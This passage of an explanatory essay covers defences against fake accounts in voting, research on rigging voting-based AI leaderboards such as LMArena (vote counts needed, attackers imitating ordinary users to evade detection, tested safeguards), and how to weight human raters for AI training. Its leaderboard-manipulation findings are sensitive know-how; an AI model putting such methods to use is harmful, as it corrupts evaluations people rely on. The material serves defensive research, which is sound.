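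Longer voting records don't remove the problem, because 21 people with the same tastes could answer 50 questions exactly as one person with 21 accounts would. A developer who wants to discount only the fake accounts therefore needs information about the voters beyond their votes. Whether it is ever fair to discount sincere people who agree is a separate question.

Proof of identity is the most direct evidence of whether several accounts belong to one person. Timing can help, since one person may open 21 accounts within an hour, but 21 real people may also sign up together after reading the same newsletter. Social ties are another clue, because strangers seldom vouch for a fake account. The cost of opening an account affects how many fake accounts to expect, but it doesn't identify who is behind them.

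### Checking only some identities

Conitzer's *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* proposes checking enough voters' identities to remove the benefit of voting from several accounts. In a majority vote between two options, if the trailing option has n votes, the organisers ask n + 1 of the leading option's voters for proof of identity. They then remove any account that doesn't respond and count again.

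In the example, y leads by 61 to 60, so the organisers ask all 61 of its voters to prove their identities. The cheat can prove only one, so 21 accounts drop out and x leads by 60 to 40. The organisers then ask 41 of x's voters, who all respond, and x wins. If the 21 accounts belong to real people, all 61 respond to the first request and y wins. The method gives the right result in both cases because it checks whether the accounts belong to different people, which the votes don't show.

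The method still needed 102 checks among 121 accounts, not many fewer than checking every account. A vote of 90 to 10 would need only 11 checks. The method also assumes that honest people respond. If two of the 61 real supporters of y choose not to show a passport, y loses its lead.

### What the defences cost honest users

Simpler defences make extra accounts or votes harder to obtain, and each has some cost for honest users:

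| Defence | What it stops | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity for everyone | Most duplicate accounts | Loss of anonymity; some people stay away |
| Login through an email, phone or social media account | Cheap mass registration | Less privacy, which may change how people use the site |
| CAPTCHA puzzles | Automated voting, but not accounts opened by hand | A small chore |
| Limit on accounts per internet address | Many accounts on one connection | People who share an address may lose access |
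| Limit on votes per account | Thousands of votes from a few accounts | The most active raters lose influence |

A limit on votes per account does nothing in the 60–40 example, since each fake account votes only once. It helps when accounts are expensive. If an attack takes 3,000 votes and the limit is ten per account, the attacker needs 300 accounts.

Organisers who know that some voters are genuine can use social ties instead. Conitzer and Yokoo assume that a cheat can link fake accounts to one another and to the cheat's real account, but can't persuade strangers to link to them. Removing the real account from the network would cut off all the fake ones from the trusted voters. The organisers therefore exclude every account whose connection to the trusted voters depends on a single other account. To guard against two people working together, they also exclude accounts that would be cut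 off if two others were removed. Honest newcomers who know only one or two members also lose their votes.

Tournesol, a non-profit platform whose users compare YouTube videos two at a time, takes a less drastic approach. It initially trusts accounts with email addresses from domains where addresses are hard to get in bulk, such as university domains, and trusted users can vouch for others. Untrusted accounts can still vote, but the platform limits their combined weight to a share of the trusted users' weight. If that share were a tenth and the 100 original raters were all trusted, the 21 new accounts would count as ten votes and x would win by 60 to 50. The result would be the same if the new accounts belonged to 21 sincere newcomers, at least until someone vouched for them.

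### Protecting the status quo

Another approach needs no trusted voters and no proof of who is genuine, only an estimate of how many accounts are fake. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon proposed making it harder to change the status quo. If fake accounts cast a share σ of all votes and every honest person votes, a proposal passes only if its share of the votes is greater than

$$\frac{1+\sigma}{2}$$

With 21 fake accounts among 121, the threshold is 58.7%, so a proposal needs at least 72 votes. Even if all 21 fake accounts support it, at least 51 of the 100 honest voters must support it too. If x is the status quo, y's 61 votes are not enough, so x stays.

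The 72-vote threshold protects x only when x is the status quo. If y is the status quo, x's 60 votes also fall short, so the fake accounts block a change that 60% of honest voters want. And if x is the status quo but the 21 accounts turn out to be real people, y fails despite having a true majority.

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) reports that honest voters can bring about change if fewer than a third of the accounts are fake. At one third, change requires more than two thirds of the votes, which honest voters can't supply even if they all agree.

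*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to cases where some honest people don't vote. If μ is the share of all accounts whose honest owners abstain, the method works when 3σ + 2μ < 1. With 10% fake accounts, μ must be below 35%. If the abstainers are a random sample of honest people, the condition becomes 3σ + μ < 1, so μ can be almost 70%. The paper also proves that no rule can do better. As in the 60–40 example, the proof constructs two situations with identical votes in which the honest and fake accounts are swapped.

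For a chatbot, the current version's behaviour could serve as the status quo, but a leaderboard that has to place a new model has no obvious equivalent. Organisers who can't keep out every fake account can still report how far to trust a result, and *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* looks for statistical ways to do this. If 21 accounts may be fake, a lead of 60 votes would survive removing them all, but a lead of one vote might not.

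### Discounts for accounts that act together

Quadratic funding, a method for subsidising public projects, has the same problem with money instead of votes. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with one donation of $21 gets no subsidy, while one with 21 donations of $1 receives $441, of which $420 is subsidy, because the method treats many small donors as evidence of wide support. A donor who can open 21 accounts can therefore secure that subsidy by giving $1 from each.

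In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed splitting the subsidy into one part for each pair of donors and reducing a pair's part the more the two give to the same projects. This limits what any two accounts can get together, so accounts that always donate to the same projects lose much of their subsidy.

But 21 neighbours who all donate to the local park, school and library would lose it too. The discount measures whether donors behave alike, so it can't identify sybils, because sincere neighbours can behave exactly like fake accounts. It may still be worth using when the alternative is to let anyone with several email addresses drain the fund.

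### How few votes can move a leaderboard

Public leaderboards of AI models attract manipulation because many let anyone vote and a high place brings publicity. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated how many votes an attacker would need to move a model up Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, using simulations based on 1.7 million real votes. Moving the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Near the bottom of the table, 381 votes were enough to move a model up four places.

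The attacker had to request far more comparisons than that, about 206,000 to move the fifth-placed model to first, because the site chooses the two models at random. But *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on comparisons between other models, because Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another. In the paper's idealised simulations, 20,000 votes raised a model by about ten places on average with this approach, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the model's own comparisons.

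Far fewer votes can change the leader. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) shows that reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader in a set of 57,477. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that deleting 0.003% of the votes was also enough. Its analysis does not assume an attacker.

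These are worst cases, in which the researchers chose the most influential votes with access to the whole dataset. The results also reflect how close the leading models were. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues required two models to change places by more than the statistical uncertainty in their scores, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. An attacker would gain less from a handful of votes if a leaderboard showed near-ties as ties.

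The leader in another dataset, MT-Bench, was much harder to change. It took 46 reversed votes out of only 3,355, and adding 5% more votes wasn't enough to change it. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because MT-Bench used expert raters and carefully written questions. Using them is a defence, but it gives up the wide range of users and questions that makes open voting useful.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, based on about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Fewer than 2,000 strategic votes moved some models up two or three places, and 10,000 moved one model up 20 places. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes on the leaderboard, so a rise of two or three places on LMArena's main text leaderboard, which has more than five million votes, might take up to 100,000 strategic votes.

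### Which safeguards worked

Min and colleagues tested several safeguards in simulation. Temporarily suspending accounts that gave the same response many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from the simplest kind of rigging, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying the responses. The more efficient methods gained nine or ten places, and discarding votes that contradicted a clear favourite reduced this to six or seven.

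That filter can discard honest votes. At its strictest setting, it removes every vote against a model that should win more than 70% of the time. If a quarter of users honestly prefer the weaker model, the filter removes all their votes and makes users look unanimous.

Looking for unusual voting patterns caught careless attackers, but both Min and colleagues and *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that attackers who imitated ordinary users could largely escape detection. The latter also tested adding a little noise to the published scores, so that attackers who copied the public ranking could be identified. More noise made them easier to catch but made the published ranking less accurate.

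Raising the cost of an attack seems more promising. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* estimates that an attack would cost about $440 without any safeguards. Refusing to count votes on repeated prompts would add about $2.20 for each comparison the attacker requests, or roughly $450,000 to move a model from fifth place to first. A company promoting its own model might avoid much of this cost because it can recognise its model's answers more easily. The rule would also discard honest users' votes on common questions.

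In January 2025, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection and limits on voting, and was adding logins and more CAPTCHAs. Its operators knew of no attempt to rig the rankings. Fleisig and colleagues recommend verified logins, a check for accounts whose votes always help the same model, and a limit on how many comparisons a user can skip, but they didn't test these measures. None of the researchers tried to change the live rankings, so it is unclear how well the site's full set of defences would prevent manipulation.

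Someone can manipulate a ranking without fake accounts or dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues moved models up as many as 15 places by adding real votes on the kinds of question each model handled best. Proof of identity can't prevent this, because every voter may be a real person giving an honest opinion. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping the questions and weighting each group equally, which would limit the effect of flooding the site with one kind of question.

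## Should rater weights reflect representativeness?

Proof of identity can establish that 21 accounts belong to 21 people, but not how much weight each person's ratings should have. That depends on what the ratings are for. A developer may want the correct answer to a question, such as whether a dose is safe, or may want to know how people would like a chatbot to behave, in which case the ratings give those people a say.

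### Five cases

Suppose ten ballots in a pool agree. How much they should count depends on why they agree:

| Why the ten ballots agree | To find a correct answer | To give people their say |
|---|---|---|
| One person has ten accounts | Count as one | Count as one |
| Ten people repeat one source | Count as one, adjusted for the source's reliability | Count as ten |
| Ten people have studied the same evidence | Count as more than one but fewer than ten | Count as ten |
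| Ten people have the same values | Count as ten, unless the values distort their view of the facts | Count as ten |
| The developer recruited ten people from a group whose fair share was five | Depends on their accuracy and shared errors | Count as five |

Ten accounts with one owner contain one person's evidence and one person's stake, so both purposes call for a single vote.

Ten people who repeat the same web page add almost no evidence about the dose, but the chatbot's behaviour will affect all ten. If the page misled them about the options, the developer can correct the mistake and ask them again, whereas reducing the weight of their votes would leave them misinformed and give them less influence.

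People who study the same evidence separately can catch one another's mistakes, but they can't correct misleading evidence, however many of them there are. Sharing evidence does not affect each person's claim to a say. For example, ten patients who have read the same leaflet must still each decide whether to take the drug.

Raters who share values can still judge some factual questions independently. Ten vegetarians can count the calories in a steak as independently as anybody else. But if the question is whether steak causes cancer, they may all hope for the same answer and make the same mistake, which would be a reason to discount their votes on that question. When a developer asks what people want, the survey should measure their values.

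Over-recruitment is the only one of these cases in which fairness calls for giving sincere individuals less than a full vote, because raters stand in for people outside the pool, and a group with twice its share of raters gets twice its share of influence. Population shares don't matter in this way when the question is factual. For a question about a drug dose, a pool full of pharmacists is good, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

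### The argument for discounting like-minded raters

A more general argument would discount like-minded raters whatever the purpose:

1. A rater's weight should match what that rater's judgement adds to everyone else's.
2. If raters' judgements are correlated, each adds less than an independent judgement would.
3. Correlated raters should therefore each have less weight.

The second premise is true of correlated errors, but ten people who like short answers aren't making the same mistake ten times. A defender of the argument could reply that preferences are still evidence of what the whole population wants. But if the developer drew the raters at random, their similarity reflects the population, and discounting it distorts the estimate. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen raters prefer x for the same reason, and 40 prefer y for 40 different reasons. If the 60 count as the square root of their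 number, or 7.7 votes, estimated support for x drops from 60% to 16%.

If the developer recruited the 60 raters through one newsletter, they may well have too much influence. The problem is then how they were recruited, and their agreement is only a symptom of it.

The first premise is harder to settle because it treats votes only as evidence. That is right for a jury, but a vote on how a chatbot should treat people is also a claim on the voter's own behalf, and that claim is no weaker when another voter wants the same thing.

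Even so, Conitzer and colleagues argue that diversity is valuable because input from diverse people makes a developer less likely to miss something important. This is a strong argument for recruiting diverse raters and reading their comments. It doesn't require giving unusual opinions extra votes, since a rater who notices a dangerous error can alert the developer regardless of that rater's weight.

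### One person, one vote

The main reply to the argument is that people are entitled to equal influence. *equality of power and fair public decision making* notes that political theorists widely regard giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. It quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who based the idea on the equal worth of all human beings.

Anonymity expresses part of this idea formally, and giving like-minded raters less weight violates it. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have answered most earlier questions alike, so the developer gives each of them a third of a vote, while Dev and Eve have a full vote each. On a new question, the first three choose x and the other two choose y, so y wins by 2 to 1. If Cleo and Dev had swapped votes on this question, x would have won by 1.67 to 1.33. Three people choose x and two choose y in both cases, but the winner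 depends on which three people choose x.

If the pool overrepresents one group, though, giving every rater an equal vote gives members of the population unequal influence. The principle of one person, one vote therefore rules out giving raters less weight because they agree with each other, but it can support weights that correct for over- or underrepresentation in the pool.

The principle also assumes that nobody can create voters quickly. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) considers a future in which digital minds break this assumption by copying themselves. If every copy has a vote and copying takes few resources, whoever makes the most copies before an election can win it. They argue that such a society would have to restrict either copying or equal voting.

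Such copies would differ from sybil accounts because each could be a separate being with its own stake. One solution is to divide the original's vote among its copies. That removes the incentive to copy, but a copy that has lived its own life for 20 years would still have only a fraction of a vote.

### When one rating mixes facts and values

Many ratings combine a factual judgment with a value judgment. Rating whether a chatbot's answer is harmful, for example, requires estimating what the answer is likely to cause and deciding how much risk is acceptable.

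Suppose 100 raters judge an answer that recommends a herbal supplement. Sixty of them would call the answer harmful if the risk of injury were above 1%, and the other 40 would do so only if the risk were above 5%. The 60 have all read the same alarming article and believe the risk is 10%. The 40 have read different sources and believe it is about 2%. The vote is therefore 60 to 40 for "harmful".

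A developer who notices the common source might count the 60 as one vote, in which case "harmful" loses by 40 to 1. But this also removes their caution, which didn't come from the article. A better method is to estimate the risk from all the evidence, counting the article once, and then ask how many raters would find that risk unacceptable:

| Best estimate of the risk | Raters who would call the answer harmful |
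|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0 |
| 2% | 60 |
| 10% | 100 |

The simple vote gives the wrong verdict only if the risk is 0.5%, while the discounted vote does so if the risk is 2% or 10%.

Developers can apply this method by asking raters separately how likely an injury is and how much risk is acceptable. This takes more of the raters' time, and it won't separate facts from values completely, because people who strongly disapprove of something may also overestimate its dangers. Separating the two is even harder for offensive language, where the harm partly consists of how people feel about it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement among annotators, reports that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does.

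Knowledge can also differ between groups. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. If women know more about the effects of sexist remarks because they hear more of them, that would be a reason to give their ratings extra weight on the factual part of the question, whatever their share of the population.

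### How representativeness weights work

A representativeness weight is a group's share of the chosen population divided by its share of the pool. Suppose a pool of 100 raters contains 80 people from group A and 20 from group B, while the population is half and half. In group A, 70% prefer answer x to answer y, compared with 20% in group B:

| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 80 | 20 | 100 |
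| Raters who prefer x | 56 | 4 | 60 |
| Weight per rater | 0.625 | 2.5 | – |
| Weighted number of raters | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Weighted support for x | 35 | 10 | 45 |

The weights reduce x's share from 60% to 45%, so x loses instead of winning. A developer can apply the same weights to a reward model by multiplying each comparison's term in the loss by the rater's weight. The Bradley–Terry gap in x's favour then changes from 0.41 to −0.20.

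The weights make the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on 20 people. The statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{Kish}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{80 \times 0.625^2 + 20 \times 2.5^2} = 64$$

By the formula, the weighted pool is about as precise as 64 raters with equal weights. The formula assumes that opinions vary equally within each group. Here they vary a little less in group B, so the weighted pool is about as precise as 70 raters drawn equally from both groups. Recruiting 50 people from each group would have avoided the loss of precision.

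Survey statisticians often cap large weights as a compromise. If the developer limits group B's weight to 2, Kish's figure rises to about 73, but B then has only 44% of the total weight and support for x is 48%.

Kish's figure differs from the effective number of independent raters, although the two are easy to confuse. Kish's figure accounts for unequal weights but assumes that raters are independent, whereas the effective number of independent raters accounts for correlated errors. If 100 raters have equal weights and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, Kish's figure is 100 but the effective number of independent raters is 9.2. With the weights from the example and the same correlation, the effective number falls to 8.8.

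The two corrections can also change a rater's weight in opposite directions. If all 20 raters from group B rely on one website, a developer looking for a correct answer should probably give them less weight, while a developer who wants to represent the population should still give each of them a weight of 2.5.

### Which population counts?

The calculation assumed that the population is half A and half B. That might be true of the country's citizens even if 80% of the chatbot's users belong to group A. If the weights were meant to represent users instead, the pool would already match them, every weight would be 1, and x would win.

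Users are a natural group for raters to represent if the question is about tone or length, since only they see the answers, but a poor one if the chatbot screens job applicants or writes about a minority that rarely uses it. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone the system will affect. They add that others may have to represent those whose preferences are hard to obtain, such as small children and animals.

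For a general-purpose chatbot, though, this population is hard to identify, because each request affects different people. A developer might reasonably use one set of weights for tone and another for safety. Census figures are much easier to find than data on who is affected, which may be why developers weight raters to represent citizens even where another population would suit the question better.

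### Which traits define a group?

Weights help only if the groups differ in their answers. If 60% of both A and B preferred x, weighting would leave the estimate at 60% but reduce the effective sample size to 64.

Demographic traits often explain little about individual raters. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, income, politics and education explained only a limited part of the variation. *Beyond Consensus* warns against assuming that an individual will judge the way their group does on average, and reports that demographics don't consistently explain differences on less socially sensitive tasks, such as judging how similar two words are.

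*P1SCO* (2026) analyzed more than 28,000 annotations of online social interactions and found that people from the same demographic group agreed with one another more than people in the pool as a whole did. But agreement within a group can still be low. In Ali and colleagues' data, agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

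The weights can be useful even when a trait predicts little about any one person's preferences, because the trait can still shift a group's average, and a weighted vote uses that average.

Combinations of traits may be more informative than single traits. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) found that combinations contributed substantially to explaining raters' answers, after earlier work with single traits had found no benefit. But each added trait multiplies the number of combinations. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations make 36, so a pool of 100 raters averages fewer than three per combination.

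*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) avoids this by estimating a separate adjustment for each age group, ethnic group and political affiliation, and adding them up. This makes good use of sparse data, but it assumes that being young has the same effect on a Democrat's preferences as on a Republican's.

### Can a few raters speak for a group?

Group B's 20 raters represent half the population. If three more of them had preferred x, it would have won with 52.5% weighted support. Even with random recruitment, the standard error of B's 20% is about 9 percentage points.

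More raters would fix this if they were drawn at random from the population. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves that majority decisions based on a large enough random sample come close to the best available for the whole population. The required sample grows with the range of policies under consideration and roughly quadruples when the permitted error is halved. But the theorem assumes random sampling. If a million raters were still 80% A and 20% B, x would still get about 60% without weights, and the extra raters would only make the developer more confident in that figure.

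Weights correct the balance between groups but not a biased selection within a group. Suppose the people from group B who sign up for paid surveys are unusual, and half of everyone in group B prefers x. True support for x is then 60%, which the unweighted figure matches by luck, while the weighted figure is 45%.

Such differences are common. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recruited about 500 people through the site Prolific and considered them fairly representative of the United States, but they were more educated and more liberal than the population. Weighting by education and politics could correct for that, but not for the time, patience or need for money that leads someone to do paid surveys, unless the developer also measured those and knew how common they were in the population.

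A community can also choose someone to speak for it. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one designated lead per community rated images on its behalf, after working with members to reach a consensus on how they wanted AI images to portray them. The lead's authority comes from this consensus, not from statistics, so Kish's formula doesn't apply. The arrangement depends on whether the community really reached a consensus and can replace a lead who ignores it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest related methods, such as electing representatives or letting people delegate their votes.

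Prompting a model to simulate a group's views is cheaper than either approach, but it seems a poor substitute. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) found that reward models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompts meant to steer them towards a target group didn't solve the problem.

### What happened when the raters changed

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how the choice of raters affects the result. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people born in 75 countries had with 21 language models. One model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and another ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is noise, since samples of 100 people were too small to separate the top ten models clearly.

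The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from their US sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited different parts of the population. Larger groups chose better than smaller ones. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 people.

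Groups of 100 white people chose better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but their choices left non-white people worse off. They may have done better overall because white people were a majority with fairly similar tastes, so sampling only them reduced the noise. Representative sampling therefore isn't always the best way to raise average satisfaction, and the case for it here is that the people left out were the ones made worse off.

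Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models, and weighted the results to match census data. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 or over. Participants chose their own topics, so some of the variation by age may reflect what people of different ages ask about. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to participants and so has an interest in showing that recruitment matters.

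Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by about 3 percentage points. Training on ratings from liberals instead of conservatives, or from white instead of Black participants, raised scores for emotional awareness by about 5 points. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave these scores, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to one group's than another's.

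The method of combining ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.24 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.16 for training on majority verdicts and 0.04 for training only on responses where all raters agreed. Raters disagreed on 85% of the responses, so requiring agreement discarded most of the data. The gap between using every rating and majority verdicts was more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. A developer who balances the rater pool and then keeps only the majority's answers may lose much of what the minority contributed.

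Changing the raters also has little effect if all the answers they see are alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries. The English answers of 21 language models matched only 41% of people's preferences, because nearly all of them leaned towards secular values and self-expression. When a model independently wrote sets of four answers, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular answers cannot express a preference for traditional values.

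For their Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the answers and balanced some of the raters. They asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. In separate experiments with an AI judge instead of human raters, models fine-tuned on such varied answers learned to favour a chosen set of values and beat the original model about 70% to 90% of the time. Models fine-tuned on independently written answers had a win rate close to chance.

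Average results can also hide a group's disagreement when AI judges are tested against human raters. *AltRA-Test* (2026) used a dataset of safety ratings to check whether AI judges preserved what human raters had in common. Four judges passed with all raters pooled, but only one of them passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latino raters.

Recruiting more raters from a group doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to that group's judgements. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found that models remained systematically distant from the largest group in its pool, which had 169 members. Models from different organisations behaved almost identically, so the researchers suspect that the bias arose earlier in training. Ratings can reveal such a gap, but they can close it only if developers train on them.

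### Weighting by stakes

Representativeness weights treat everyone in the chosen population alike, even if a decision matters far more to some of them. *Democracy and Proportionality* (Brighouse and Fleurbaey, 2010) proposes instead that power should be proportional to people's stakes in the decision. On this view, people should have equal votes only when their stakes are roughly equal, as they may be in a general election.

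Suppose a developer asks 100 people whether a chatbot should present information in elaborate diagrams. Ninety sighted people find the diagrams slightly nicer, and ten blind people can't use them. If each blind person has 20 times as much at stake, weighting votes by stakes rejects the diagrams by 200 to 90. Equal weights would keep them by 90 to 10, and so would representativeness weights if the pool matched the population. A discount for like-mindedness could reduce the influence of the ten further, because they all object for the same reason.

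Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't think strong feelings alone justify more power, so a sighted designer who hates diagrams gets no extra votes. Stakes have to be something others can assess, which is hard. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) notes that people can misreport their stakes, that different kinds of stake may not be comparable, and that money is a poor measure of dignity or irreversible harm. It recommends showing how the result changes under different plausible scales. In the example, the diagrams lose whenever a blind person's stake is more than nine times a sighted person's, so the developer doesn't need an exact figure.

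Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, accept that the people a decision affects should have a say, but they reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's way of weighting votes and defend a criterion based on personal autonomy instead.

### The square-root rule

The square-root discount for suspicious accounts resembles a well-known rule for international councils. In 1946 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose considered delegates who each cast a single vote on behalf of a whole country. If n citizens vote yes or no independently and at random, the chance that one citizen's vote decides the country's position is about

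$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

If citizens vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the chance that one citizen's vote decides their country's position is about 8% with 100 citizens and 0.8% with 10,000. A country with 100 times as many citizens should therefore have ten times as much power in the council, so that every citizen has the same influence. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, reach a similar rule when delegates choose from a range of policies instead of voting yes or no. Poland lobbied for square-root weights in the EU's Council of Ministers in 2007, as Maaser and Napel note in an earlier paper.

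This does not support discounting like-minded people, because the rule assumes that citizens of the same country vote independently. Kurz and colleagues find that if opinion divides along national lines, weights should quickly become proportional to population instead.

*Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) helps explain why. It looks for the weights that bring the council's vote as close as possible to the popular vote, by minimising

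$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(S - \sum_{\lambda} w_\lambda \chi_\lambda\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where S is the margin of yes votes over no votes among all citizens, w_λ is the weight of country λ, and χ_λ is 1 if its delegate votes yes and −1 if not. If countries are independent of one another and both answers are equally likely, the best weight is the average size of the margin within the country. For independent voters, that is about 8 votes among 100 citizens and 80 among 10,000, which gives the square-root rule. If citizens influence one another and usually split 60 to 40, the margins are 20 and 2,000, which are proportional to population.

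When a delegate casts one vote for a bloc, the bloc should get more weight the more its members agree. Weighting each bloc by the square root of its size compensates for a delegate who turns a narrow internal majority into a unanimous vote. AI developers have each rater's own ballot, so they don't need this correction.

### Protecting the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues proposed in 2024, ignores group sizes. It learns a reward function for each group and trains the language model to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. In the earlier example, x satisfies 70% of group A and 20% of group B, while y satisfies 30% and 80%. The less satisfied group is at 20% with x and 30% with y, so y is better by this standard. If the model can vary its answer, it should give each answer half the time, so people in both groups have a 50% chance of getting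 the one they prefer.

Recruiting too many people from one group doesn't change this result, so the method needs no census figures. But the result depends heavily on how groups are defined. If the developer recognises a third group of two raters who both prefer x, y satisfies nobody in that group. The lowest share of people satisfied in any group is now 20% with x and zero with y, so x wins. Two raters have reversed the decision, which gives others an incentive to present themselves as a separate group.

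### Giving groups different models

A single model can't please everybody, whatever the weights. Kirk and colleagues found that even the most popular model in their US sample would be a person's first choice out of four less than half the time. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found an average correlation of only 0.04 between the individual model rankings of 115 active Chatbot Arena users and the overall ranking, using Bradley–Terry scores. Noise may explain part of the low correlation, since each user's votes cover few of the possible comparisons.

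One response is to vary the answers in proportion to people's preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that does this by inferring which distributions of opinion could have produced the comparisons. With the weighted figures from the example, a proportional model would write x 45% of the time and y 55%. A random person would then get their preferred answer 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if the model always wrote y. The method also doesn't correct for an unrepresentative pool of raters, so without representativeness weights it would write x 60% of the time.

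Separate models do better, because if group A gets x and group B gets y, 75% of people get the answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues describe several methods that sort raters by demographics or by inferred preferences and fit a reward model to each set. Sorting by preferences avoids assuming that people want what their demographic group wants. Developers can go further and adapt the model to each user, but Halpern and colleagues warn that this could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing beliefs.

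Giving users separate models reduces the need for rater weights on matters such as tone, where one person's choice doesn't harm others. But if a chatbot helps someone write a defamatory article, it affects the article's target, who would have no say if users each got the model they prefer. For such requests, the developer still needs a common rule and has to decide whose ratings should shape it.
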